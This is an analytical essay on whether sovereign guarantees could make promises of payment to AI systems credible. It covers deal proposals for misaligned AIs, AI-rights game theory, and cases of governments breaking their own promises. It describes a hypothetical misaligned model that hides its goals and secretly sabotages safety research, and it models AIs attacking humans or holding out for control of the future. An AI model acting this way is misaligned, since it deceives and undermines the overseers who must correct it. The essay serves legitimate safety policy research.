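# Sovereign Guarantees for Promises to AI and the Record of Governments Breaking Their Own Promises

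## What a state guarantee is, and why one might back a promise to an AI

A sovereign guarantee is a state's promise to pay or perform if another party fails to do so. Governments guarantee export credits and the debts of public companies, among other things, and the promisee (the party receiving the promise) can then accept terms it would refuse from the original debtor alone. Some AI safety researchers have proposed paying AI systems for honesty or safe work, including systems whose goals conflict with ours, but they have had to ask why an AI would expect to be paid. A state guarantee is one possible answer. Whether it is a good one depends largely on how governments treat their own promises once keeping them becomes expensive, and there is a long historical record of how they have done so.

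### The deal

*Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a worked example of the idea. In its scenario, an AI company in 2028 has a model that does nearly all of its software engineering. The model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it hides this. It is too weak to seize power, so it mostly does its job but occasionally sabotages safety research where nobody can easily check.

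The company offers to donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the AI's interests, if the AI demonstrates its misalignment, stops the sabotage and discloses the security holes it has found. A third party holds most of the money in escrow until the world has come safely through the transition to advanced AI, when investigators with better tools can establish whether the AI kept its side of the bargain. If the company can confirm some of the good behaviour earlier, the AI may direct some of the money then, to any harmless use.

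The proposal concerns an AI with less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. A stronger model that may not share its goals will soon replace it, so even a modest payment can beat its alternatives. Whether such a system really wants anything is a separate question. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood, told Transformer for *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals". On that view, an AI doubts a promise if it behaves as a doubter would and turns the offer down.

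Redwood Research regards this doubt as the central bottleneck. The company lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to expect it to keep even when keeping it has become costly. It can compensate by offering more. Suppose an AI would accept a guaranteed payment of 100. If it thinks the chance of being paid is one in four, the company has to offer 400, at least if the AI values resources in proportion to their amount. An AI with modest wants is cheap to pay but hard to compensate for doubt, because past some point a larger payment adds nothing it cares about. An implausibly high offer can also look like a trick.

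### Why the AI might doubt payment

AIs are not legal persons, so an AI cannot own a promised donation, sign a contract or sue if the money doesn't arrive. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a template that the research group Forethought wrote for AI companies to adopt, adds that no law and few social norms protect AI systems from fraud.

The AI also has reason to doubt that the offer is real. Developers choose what a model learns from and sees, and they routinely place models in invented situations to study how they behave. An offer of money for a confession looks much like one of those situations. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies stop faking such offers, reserve a fixed string of text for true statements, and compensate AIs that lose out by helping. Forethought's draft turns these ideas into company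 rules, but the imaginary company in its template only states an intention to compensate AIs. It makes no firm commitment and leaves the details unsettled.

Developers and researchers have a little experience of paying AIs what they promised. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers donated $4,000. The money changed the model's behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish did. One kept promise of $4,000 is weak evidence that a promise of millions due in fifteen years would be kept.

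Timing makes all of this worse, because the AI performs first. By the time payment is due, the company has the confession, has probably retired the model, and may have new owners, new rivals and less cash. Most of the good reasons it had for making the promise in 2028 no longer apply.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

AI companies do revise their public commitments, and the best-documented case concerns safety rather than payment. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the policy's core commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in force from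 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer stops while others carry on. An executive told TIME, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still makes a narrower promise in an appendix. It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, but only for as long as it believes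 it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if all the relevant ones have strong measures.

This is milder than a broken contract, because the pledge was conditional all along. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. By the policy's second version, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had thought an actual pause unlikely, and they prefer an open revision to a commitment the company would not follow. They also record that people who had read the pledge as binding lost trust in Anthropic's word, and that the company had done nothing to correct that reading.

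In an April 2026 revision of its policy, Anthropic spelled out that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it did. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company held back general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. The company may well be as cautious as before, but the choice is now its own. The chief executive and a company officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with a trust that has a role in the company's governance. Nobody who relied on the old text has a vote. For an AI waiting for a payment in 2040, a developer that can choose whether to pay is worth much less than one that has to.

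### Schemes without the state

The existing proposals try to make someone other than the developer responsible for keeping the promise. Redwood Research's proposed foundation would have a board of trustees to represent misaligned AIs that have made deals, within the law and without endangering people. The trustees and the AI would decide together how to use the AI's donation, which could go to computing power for the AI to reflect on its own values, a cause it favours, or investments for later. The AI then has to trust the foundation more than the company. Redwood admits that binding trustees to such a mission might be pretty hard, because nobody designed trust law for AI beneficiaries, and it suggests choosing trustees who care about the task. It also wants some legal recourse if the trustees betray their mission, and it doubts that the United States is the ideal home for the foundation.

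In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) develops a scheme that came out of a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs separate contracts with several named people. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person a set compensation if the AIs comply and would spend the resources acceptably. Because both sides take on obligations, each agreement is an ordinary contract that an ordinary court can enforce. Each person then promises the AI to spend the money, or any court settlement that replaces it, as the AI asks. No court will enforce that last promise, so the AIs suggest people they trust, preferably spread over several countries.

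Nardo places these ideas on a spectrum, from those where an AI relies more on courts deciding novel cases in its favour to those where it relies more on particular humans keeping their word. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AIs legal rights of their own and is at the courts end. Redwood's foundation is in the middle, and Weil's scheme is at the other end. Nardo has come to think that most of the credibility will come from the particular humans involved.

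A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the named people would be tempted to keep the money, and suggested that an escrow agent hold it while they only judge whether the AI has met the conditions. This reduces the temptation but doesn't help an AI that cannot tell whether the contract exists, a problem for which Nardo admits to having no clever solution. Both schemes also depend on private parties, possibly for a long time, since another commenter argued that nobody should pay out until the period of acute danger from AI has passed. Companies may fail and people may die before then, and a valid contract claim against an insolvent developer recovers very little money.

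### What a state could add

A state has more money than most companies and can raise more through taxes. It usually outlives both companies and its own officials. It can also make promises that no company has the authority to make. Redwood Research notes that a powerful AI might hold out for a substantial share of control over the future, which no company has the right to give. Even a smaller bargain may include terms that need public consent, such as a right to hold property or permission to keep running. Some people who work on deals with AIs have therefore suggested that governments may have to be the human counterparty, or at least organise one, though they think this is unlikely at present.

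A guarantee might also help a little with the deception problem. A statute is harder for a developer to forge than a contract, because the developer would also have to forge the debates, news reports and court rulings that surround it. An AI that gets all its information through its developer still could not be sure the guarantee was real.

The objection is that no government would agree to this. Stephen Fowler, replying to Nardo, wrote that he suspects, but cannot prove, that the approach would be "totally unpalatable to any major government". He also thinks it makes blackmail by AIs more likely, and that prominent researchers should not come to feel obliged to a non-human entity. In his view, if safety depends on bribing an AI for a few years, something has already gone seriously wrong. (Another commenter agreed that it had, and took this as a reason to bargain.) Fowler's suspicion about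 governments seems most plausible for open negotiation with a system known to be hostile, and less so for a general law that backs contracts with human trustees. But distaste matters even if a government does sign, because voters who disliked a promise when it was made are unlikely to defend it when payment is due.

### Forms of state backing

People use "guarantee" loosely for several different arrangements. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay a trustee $100 million in 2040 if an AI keeps its side of a deal.

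Under a payment guarantee, which is a sovereign guarantee in the strict sense, the developer remains the debtor and the state pays only if the developer does not. Under a direct government promise, the state itself owes the $100 million from the start. The claim then doesn't depend on any company surviving until 2040, but no company is liable if the state fails to pay. A statute granting rights allows an AI, or a trustee on its behalf, to own property, make contracts and sue. The developer still pays, and the statute need not commit any public money. Money set aside in advance moves from the developer or the treasury into a trust or escrow account on the day of signing. Nobody then has to decide to pay in 2040, although a government could still seize the fund, tax it or forbid its release.

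A state defaults when it fails to pay a debt on the agreed terms, whether or not it still admits owing the money. It repudiates a debt when it denies that the promise binds it. The difference matters to a trustee because a state in default may later settle for part of the sum, while a state that has repudiated the debt claims there is nothing to settle. In either case, under the rule of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the state or seize its property without its consent, which lawyers call a waiver.

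### Five steps from promise to payment

If a human trustee can act for the AI, as in Redwood's foundation, the AI does not need to be a legal person. The trustee's claim against the state still has to pass five steps.

1. The official who made the promise had legal authority to bind the state.
2. A court may hear the case, which requires a waiver that covers this kind of claim and a claimant whom the law allows to bring it.
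3. The law finds the state liable and gives an adequate remedy. A court might agree that the state broke its promise and still award nothing, or award damages when the AI wanted the thing itself.
4. Someone releases the money. A judgment is not a payment, and in many systems public money moves only under an appropriation, a legislature's authorization to spend it.
5. The legislature has not rewritten the promise in the meantime.

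If a claim has a nine in ten chance of passing each of the five steps, given that it passed the earlier ones, it will pass all five about 59 percent of the time. An AI that reasoned this way would want to be promised roughly 1.7 times what it would accept for certain. The nine in ten figure is an illustration, and the real odds differ greatly between countries and between kinds of promise.

A careful drafter can check the official's authority, the court's jurisdiction, the available remedies and the budget rules on the day of signing. But the legislature can rewrite the promise at any time afterward, even between a court's judgment and the treasury's payment, and the legislators who would vote for the change may not yet be in office when the promise is signed.

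## Why a government's promise is hard to believe

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare, and knows exactly what its policies will do, will often want to abandon its earlier plans. Economists call this time inconsistency. A government can make a promise in good faith and still have reason to break it once the other side has done its part.

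To encourage invention, a government promises inventors a temporary monopoly through patents. Once an invention exists, cancelling its patent would make the product cheaper without undoing the invention. In Kydland and Prescott's other example, the government makes a threat. It doesn't want people to build houses on a certain flood plain, so it announces that it will not protect anyone who does. People build there anyway because they know the government will want dams and levees once the houses are standing.

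The general argument needs only two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what private people do in the first and second periods, π₂ the government's policy in the second, and S the welfare of society. People in the first period try to foresee π₂, so x₁ depends on it. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would choose it so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

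The first two terms are the policy's effects in its own period, and the third is its effect on what people did earlier because they expected it. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ leaves out the third term, since x₁ has already happened. In a deal with an AI, x₁ is the confession and π₂ is the payment. In 2028 the third term is large because the prospect of payment produces the confession. By 2040 the AI has already confessed, so the third term drops out and mostly the cost of paying remains.

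Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when the later government weighs the whole future correctly, because nothing makes it take account of how its choice affected decisions that people made earlier. People who understand this will not believe the promise in the first place. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains why the two won the Nobel memorial prize in economics, the result is lower welfare than a government able to bind itself could achieve. In the AI case, the loss is that the government never gets the confession.

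An AI has less reason than an inventor to believe a government's promise. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the government at least counts the inventor's losses, because the inventor is a citizen. A misaligned AI has no vote, and most voters would probably give its losses little or no weight.

### The power to repeal

Kydland and Prescott propose that governments follow rules instead of deciding afresh each time. A rule helps only if it is hard to change, and a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted. Lawyers call this legislative supremacy. It has a good democratic justification, since otherwise a majority long out of office could go on governing people who never voted for it. But a later legislature can undo a statute with the same authority that makes it more impressive than a company's contract. A clause forbidding repeal is little help where the next legislature can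 repeal that clause too.

Constitutions prevent an ordinary majority from changing some rules, and a rule is also harder to change when several people or bodies, called veto players, must agree to the change. These arrangements make promises harder to break, but people can amend constitutions too.

A government can also formally keep a promise but take back its value by other means, such as a tax. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a similar temptation in its example of a tax on capital. A government that could commit itself would keep the tax low, because people save less when they expect a high one. Once they have saved, the government no longer has that reason to keep the tax low. A trust fund for an AI would create the same temptation.

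### When keeping a promise pays

None of this means that governments always break their word. They do not routinely cancel patents as soon as an invention appears, and an obvious reason is that they want more inventions. A simple condition captures the choice. Suppose a payment has fallen due. Let P be the cost of paying, C the immediate legal and political cost of breaking the promise, and G the yearly gain from being trusted. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit a year from now. A state that breaks its word saves P, suffers C, and loses G every year from next year on. Those lost gains are worth δG + δ²G + δ³G and so on, which adds up to δG/(1−δ). The state therefore pays if

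P < C + δG/(1−δ)

If P = 100, C = 20 and G = 5, the right side is 20 + 45 = 65 at δ = 0.90, and the state breaks its word. At δ = 0.95 it is 20 + 95 = 115, and the state pays. The change happens at a discount factor of about 0.94, or a discount rate of 6.25 percent a year. Two governments with the same laws, debt and reputation to lose can therefore behave in opposite ways because one is slightly less patient.

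The condition does not include the value of what the promisee did. If the AI's confession was worth 1,000 to the state, the deal was excellent in 2028, but that value gives the state no reason to pay in 2040. Past performance matters only if people who might make similar deals later are watching, in which case it affects the decision through G.

A government's patience depends partly on politics. A state may last for centuries, but the people who decide for it expect to be in office for a few years. A minister might have a discount factor of 0.97 and a 93 percent chance each year of still being in office a year later. If she doesn't care what happens after she leaves office, her effective discount factor is about 0.90, and with the numbers above she doesn't pay.

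The condition also assumes that a state loses trust permanently. If trust returns after ten years, the loss at δ = 0.95 is worth about 38 instead of 95, so the right side falls to 58 and the state breaks its promise. Paying becomes the better choice only if the state expects distrust to last at least about 36 years. Theories of repayment through reputation therefore depend heavily on how long creditors remember.

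### Rights as a transfer

The proposal to give AIs legal rights rests on a similar calculation. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) treats humans and AIs as two players in a game. The AIs are misaligned and roughly as capable as humans, so they could win or lose a conflict. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals, and an AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

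The table gives the payoffs, with the AIs' first and the humans' second. The numbers are schematic, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Outcome | No rights | Basic protective rights |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack; humans attack or exploit | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| AIs attack; humans leave them alone | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs do not attack; humans attack or exploit | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 |
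| Neither moves against the other | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Without rights, humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

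Salib and Goldstein then give the AIs basic protective rights, such as the right not to be deleted and perhaps not to have their goals altered without consent. Humans may still make the AIs work for them all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. The legal penalty for going further moves 1,500 from humans to AIs in the third row. An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. Neither side attacks, although the arrangement is unkind to the AIs.

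Salib and Goldstein think the arrangement would not last, partly because it depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. Humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, which requires more than 4,000 in total.

The other reason is time inconsistency. In the model, the law constrains people in the short run but can change over time, so humans can grant the rights, wait until the AIs have ruled out attacking, and then abolish them. In the table, that raises the humans' payoff from 3,500 to 5,000. The gain is exactly the 1,500 they had given up by granting the rights, so more generous rights are more tempting to repeal. If AIs foresee the repeal, they attack first. Humans who foresee that do the same, and both sides' payoffs return to 1,000. If humans expect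 AIs to grow stronger, they have a further reason to attack while they still can.

### Rights to trade

Contract rights work differently because a contract leaves both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's small trading game, a buyer and a seller each decide whether to perform. The buyer's payoff is listed first.

| Outcome | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
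| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Both perform | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Without a contract, this is another prisoner's dilemma, though a smaller one. Under a contract, a court makes a party that cheats pay compensation, which leaves it with 2 instead of 5 after the costs of the lawsuit. Keeping the agreement yields 3, so both sides keep it. Humans and AIs could use such a contract for ordinary exchanges, such as computing power for a new vaccine, but not for a promise not to destroy each other, since a successful attack might leave no court and no one to bring a claim.

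An attack still yields 5,000 and a trade only 3. Salib and Goldstein respond that trades can be repeated, whereas an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each player has earned 5,001. Humans who abolished the AIs' contract rights would also lose their own future gains, so Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to keep the arrangement going. They add that mutual attack remains possible even then, because a player that expects an attack still does best by attacking. They see granting rights as a way for humans to signal that they intend to trade.

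Salib and Goldstein's calculation treats a gain in the thousandth round as equal to a gain today. They acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore discounting, and write that adding it would generally "simply mean more iterations were required for cooperation to dominate". This is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of δ per round, an endless series of trades worth 3 each, starting now, is worth 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, the footnote is right, and the number of rounds needed rises from 1,667 to 3,583. If δ is 0.999, the whole series is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

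The appendix doesn't fix this. Its formal demonstration also leaves out discounting, and it uses milder numbers, with 10 for a successful attack and 4 for each round in which both sides cooperate, so three rounds of cooperation are worth 12, more than an attack. Discounting would matter little there, since an endless series of trades worth 4 each beats a prize of 10 whenever δ is above 0.6. The prize is 2.5 times the gain from one trade in the appendix and about 1,667 times in the main text, and the larger ratio makes the argument so sensitive to patience.

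The discount factor of 0.9994 applies to each round, so how demanding it is depends on how often the parties trade. If they trade once a year, it implies a discount rate of about 0.06 percent, far below what any government uses. At a more ordinary rate of 5 percent a year, they would have to trade about 82 times a year, and their yearly gains from trade would be roughly 5 percent of what one side could seize. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts between humans and AIs, and the gains in an economy of that size might well be large enough. So the argument survives discounting if trade is large relative to what one side could seize, which is a much stronger requirement than trade lasting a long time.

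Salib and Goldstein's model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 however many trades came before, as though the attacker lost everything it had earned from them. If a player keeps its past gains, those gains don't affect whether it should attack now, and in every round it compares 5,000 with the value of the trades still to come. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation needs a series with no fixed last round. If past gains are safe, cooperation would fail with a known end, because in the last round a player would choose between 3 from trading and 5,000 from attacking.

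Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could keep hiring humans even after surpassing them at every task, provided that the AIs' scarcest resource is one humans don't need, such as specialised chips. They expect this trade to break down if the scarcest resource is energy, which humans need to live.

Treating humanity as a single player also hides conflicts of interest within a country. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, whose Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants and used them to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, and the country lost much of its commercial class. Trade was valuable to Portugal, but the Inquisition was largely autonomous and did not bear most of the loss. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show why traders need protection from violence as well as contract rights. It also shows that gains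 to a country as a whole will not protect a promisee from an institution that profits by breaking the promise. But Salib and Goldstein also cite research linking trade to peace, including a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Trade probably does help, but this evidence doesn't show whether it would outweigh a prize as large as the one in their model.

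What Salib and Goldstein offer AIs is also in some tension with what they tell humans. They reassure readers who worry that nobody could take AI rights back by arguing that humans would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs after a frightening incident, and that the rights would be unlikely to stop them. That may reassure humans, but it would also give an AI reason to doubt that it could rely on those rights.

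### One payment, due later

A guaranteed payment for an AI's confession looks like a trade when the parties sign, since each side gets something it values more than what it gives up. By the time the money is due, it has become a transfer in which the state pays 100 and gets nothing more from that AI, just as humans in the first table give up 1,500 by respecting the AIs' protective rights. Spending public money to cover for a company that has not paid is also hardly popular.

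In the trading game, an outside court reduces the buyer's payoff for not paying from 5 to 2. A court can do this to a private company and may do it to a state, but the state's legislature can change the law the court applies.

The AI also cannot count on future dealings, because by 2040 the state may no longer need to buy confessions from AIs. If so, the trust of AIs adds nothing to G, and with C at 20 the state pays only if the bill is below 20. It would pay 100 at δ = 0.95 only if the trust of other people, such as bondholders and contractors, were worth at least 4.2 a year and depended on how the state treats AIs. They might well regard a broken promise to an AI as a special case with no bearing on their own claims.

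Paying in instalments changes little if the AI has already done its part, because a state that stops paying keeps all the remaining instalments. If the AI also works in stages, each payment buys the next piece of work, and the deal becomes more like repeated trade. An AI could disclose security holes one at a time, but it can't easily admit in stages that it is misaligned.

Whether a state makes a single payment due far in the future depends mostly on C, the harm it would suffer by defaulting. A modest sum may be safe, since a rich state could find a lawsuit and a scandal more troublesome than the bill. But C will be small if the official who signed had no authority to bind the state, or if no court will hear the claim.

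## Who can bind the state, and who can sue it

A company agent's promise usually binds the company if the agent appeared to have the power to make it, even if the company had privately told him not to. Lawyers call this apparent authority. An official's promise binds the US federal government only if the official had actual authority, meaning a statute or valid regulation gave him the power to make it.

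The US Supreme Court applied this rule to wheat farmers in Idaho in *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945 the farmers applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with a government-owned insurer. They told the local committee, the insurer's agent, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres over winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. But a regulation published the month before excluded reseeded wheat, and the insurer refused to pay when drought destroyed most of the crop in July.

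A jury found for the farmers and Idaho's highest court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, five to four. The majority accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, and it assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But it held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his powers, even if the agent doesn't know the limits. It reasoned that Congress sets the conditions for spending public money, and that if a mistaken official could bind the treasury, he could spend what Congress had refused to spend.

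The rule often puts the loss on the person least able to prevent it. Justice Jackson, dissenting, called it absurd to suppose that every farmer knows what is in the Federal Register, the government's daily publication of its rules. He wrote that a farmer who read it all would have no time to plant crops. Banks and bond investors have less of an excuse because they can hire lawyers to check, but they have also lost large sums this way.

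### Two nuclear plants and no power

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency in Washington State, sold bonds with a face value of about $2.25 billion to build two nuclear plants. Repaying them with interest would have cost about $7.2 billion. The agency could not levy taxes, so investors relied on 88 utilities, mostly local public bodies and rural cooperatives, which had agreed to pay for shares of whatever electricity the plants could produce. They had to pay even if the plants produced none, under what lawyers called a "dry hole" clause. If one utility defaulted, others had to cover its share.

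The agency abandoned both plants in January 1982, when each was less than a quarter built. The bondholders' trustee, Chemical Bank, sued to make the utilities pay. In *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington held that the state's cities and public utility districts had never had the legal power to sign their agreements, which were therefore *ultra vires* and void.

State law let these bodies buy electricity, but the court said that an unconditional duty to pay, even if no electricity was produced, was hardly buying it. They could also build or acquire power plants, but under this agreement they owned no part of the plants and had little control over them. Most proposals took effect automatically unless utilities holding 20 percent objected within 15 days. The bank argued that the power to provide electricity implied a power to pay for it, and that nobody would have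 bought the bonds without the guarantee. The court replied that the guarantee may well have been needed to sell the bonds, but that this did not give the bodies authority to make it.

Washington's legislature could have authorised the arrangement in a few lines. South Carolina had a statute letting its cities promise payment "whether or not a project is completed", and several other states had similar ones. Washington had no such statute, and its statute for jointly developing nuclear plants required each participant to own a share and forbade making any participant liable for the others' debts.

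It is less clear whether the defect was obvious in advance. The court noted that the authority of some 16 participants had been questioned from the outset. But the trial judge had upheld the power of nearly all the Washington utilities to sign, and Justice Utter's dissent treated the contract as a form of purchase that could have looked economical when they signed it. Degginger (1984), in *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*, argued that the court had misapplied its own distinction between primary and secondary *ultra vires*. The primary kind is a lack of any power to act, and the secondary is a flaw in how a body used a power it had, which courts can sometimes forgive. Degginger thought the ruling was too technical where statutes and later legislative acts showed approval. A lawyer checking authority in 1976 could therefore have made only an informed prediction of how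 a court would rule seven years later.

A later opinion in the Supreme Court of Washington's *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* records that the trial court released all 88 utilities after the ruling, including those outside Washington. The agency's 1983 default was then the largest municipal bond default in American history. According to the Los Angeles Times' *WPPSS Settlement Approved* (1989), a federal judge approved settlements that would distribute $750 million to bondholders. The amount was about $800 million by the time an appeals court approved the deal, the Los Angeles Times' *WPPSS Settlement OKd* (1992) reported. That is about 36 percent of the bonds' face value. The Bond Buyer's timeline, *WPPSS*, puts the recovery at about 10 cents on the dollar. The two figures would roughly agree if the lower one included all the interest bondholders had expected in the amount owed, since $800 million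 is about 11 percent of $7.2 billion.

### Mozambique's hidden debts

In 2013 and 2014, three new state-owned companies in Mozambique borrowed from the banks Credit Suisse and VTB to buy patrol boats, a tuna fleet and shipyards from the shipbuilding group Privinvest. The purchases came to nearly $2 billion, more than 12 percent of the country's GDP. The finance minister, Manuel Chang, signed state guarantees for the loans. Two of the three loans stayed hidden from the public until 2016, according to *Mozambique Constitutional Court declares secret debts void*, a statement by the campaign group Debt Justice. The companies failed, and the lenders sought repayment from the state.

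Mozambique objected that Chang had no power to sign the guarantees. Its constitution lets only parliament set limits on state guarantees, and his far exceeded the ceilings in the budget laws for 2013 and 2014. They also lacked the approval of the Administrative Court, which audits public spending. The country's Constitutional Council declared the tuna company's loan and guarantee void in June 2019, as Mozambique News Reports & Clippings' *Constitutional Council declares Ematum loan void* (2019) reported. In May 2020, in a case brought by 2,000 citizens and a civil society group, the Council also voided the other two loans and their guarantees. Mozambique News Reports & Clippings' *Constitutional Council rules secret debt null and void* (2020) predicted that the second ruling would make it very difficult for the banks to win in London, where the contracts required disputes to be heard.

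English law was more favourable to the banks than the newsletter expected, because it can hold a state to promises its officials make with apparent authority. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a $3 billion bond that Ukraine had sold to Russia ten years earlier. It held that Ukraine's finance minister had apparent authority to issue the bond even if he had broken Ukrainian law in doing so, and sent Ukraine's separate defence of duress to trial. But a lender can't rely on apparent authority if it had good reason to doubt the official's power. Mozambique's budget ceilings were public law, so the banks could not be sure of winning.

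Mozambique also claimed sovereign immunity. Fountain Court's *Commercial Court hands down judgment in Tuna Bonds case* (2024), written by the barristers' chambers that represented VTB, says the immunity dispute depended particularly on whether officials had authority to execute the guarantees. An official who lacks authority to give a guarantee may also lack authority to waive the state's immunity, so a claim can fail at both of the first two steps for the same reason. Britain's State Immunity Act 1978 offers creditors another route because it denies immunity for commercial transactions, including loan guarantees.

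No court in London decided whether the guarantees were valid. Credit Suisse and several other lenders settled just before the trial in 2023, and VTB and a Portuguese bank settled in June 2024, before the judge had ruled. According to the High Court judgment, these settlements cost about $363 million, compared with alleged liabilities of around $1 billion. The tuna company's creditors had done better. Mozambique had exchanged their loan for government bonds, which its parliament approved. Club of Mozambique reported that the country kept renegotiating those bonds even after the Council declared the original loan void. In 2024 the judge estimated that Mozambique still owed the bondholders about $1.4 billion in payments up to 2031, and noted that nobody disputed their rights. Parliament had the power to approve the debt, and its later vote was probably worth more to the creditors than the original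 guarantee.

The guarantees cost Mozambique money even though its highest constitutional authority considers them void. By March 2016 it had paid almost $300 million on two of the loans. Privinvest argued that it owed no compensation because Mozambique had known its laws and paid voluntarily. The judge disagreed, because the guarantees existed as signed documents and refusing to pay would have exposed the country to accusations that it did not honour its obligations.

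He also found that Privinvest had bribed Chang to sign. In December 2024 a judge ordered the company to pay Mozambique $534 million plus $40 million in interest. *'Tuna Bonds' Appeal Successfully Struck Out* (2026), by Mozambique's solicitors Peters & Peters, reports that the Court of Appeal struck out Privinvest's appeal on 6 May 2026 after the group failed to provide the security the court had ordered. Privinvest's chairman, Iskandar Safa, had died in January 2024, and on 21 October 2026 the same court let Mozambique pursue his widow. According to The National's *Lebanese widow can be pursued for husband's role in $2bn corruption scandal* (2026), she had argued that English courts had no jurisdiction over a claim concerning a foreign estate, but the judge held that under Lebanese law an heir takes on the debts personally. She may still appeal. A government source quoted in allAfrica's *Mozambique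 Committed to Recovering 1.9 Billion Us Dollars* said the state would do everything to recover that sum.

### Permission to sue

In the first decades of the United States, if the federal government didn't pay what it owed under a properly authorised contract, the other party had to ask Congress for a private law ordering payment. Congress created the Court of Claims in 1855 to relieve itself of this work, but at first the court could only report its findings and recommend a bill. Congress gave it power to enter judgments in 1863. Two years later the Supreme Court refused to hear appeals from it, because the Treasury could still in effect revise the Court of Claims's decisions. In 1866 Congress removed the clause that gave the Treasury this power.

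The Tucker Act of 1887 widened this consent into roughly its modern form. It lets people sue the federal government for money on claims based on the Constitution, a federal statute or regulation, or a contract. The Court of Federal Claims in Washington, D.C., now hears these cases without juries, and claimants generally have six years to sue. Federal district courts can also hear most claims up to $10,000, but not most procurement disputes, which have their own statute.

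The contract may be written, or a court may infer it from what the parties did. The Act doesn't cover obligations that a court would impose without an agreement because it would be unfair for one side to keep a benefit. So the Idaho farmers could not have avoided the rule on authority by calling their claim one for unjust enrichment. Some real agreements also fall outside the Act. In *Kania v. United States* (1981), the Court of Claims refused to award damages to a man who said that prosecutors had broken a promise of immunity. It left open the possibility of a claim if an official had specific authority to promise money and did so.

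A claimant who wins normally gets damages, not an order for specific performance, which would require the government to do what it promised. The Court of Federal Claims has only narrow powers to give orders. District courts have wider powers under the Administrative Procedure Act, in which Congress consented to suits for remedies other than money damages. That consent doesn't apply where another statute implicitly forbids the remedy, and courts have read the Tucker Act as forbidding orders to perform a federal contract. The government can therefore usually get out of a contract by paying for the breach, as it did in the *Winstar* litigation over failed savings banks. Damages are a poor remedy for someone who was promised something that money can't easily replace.

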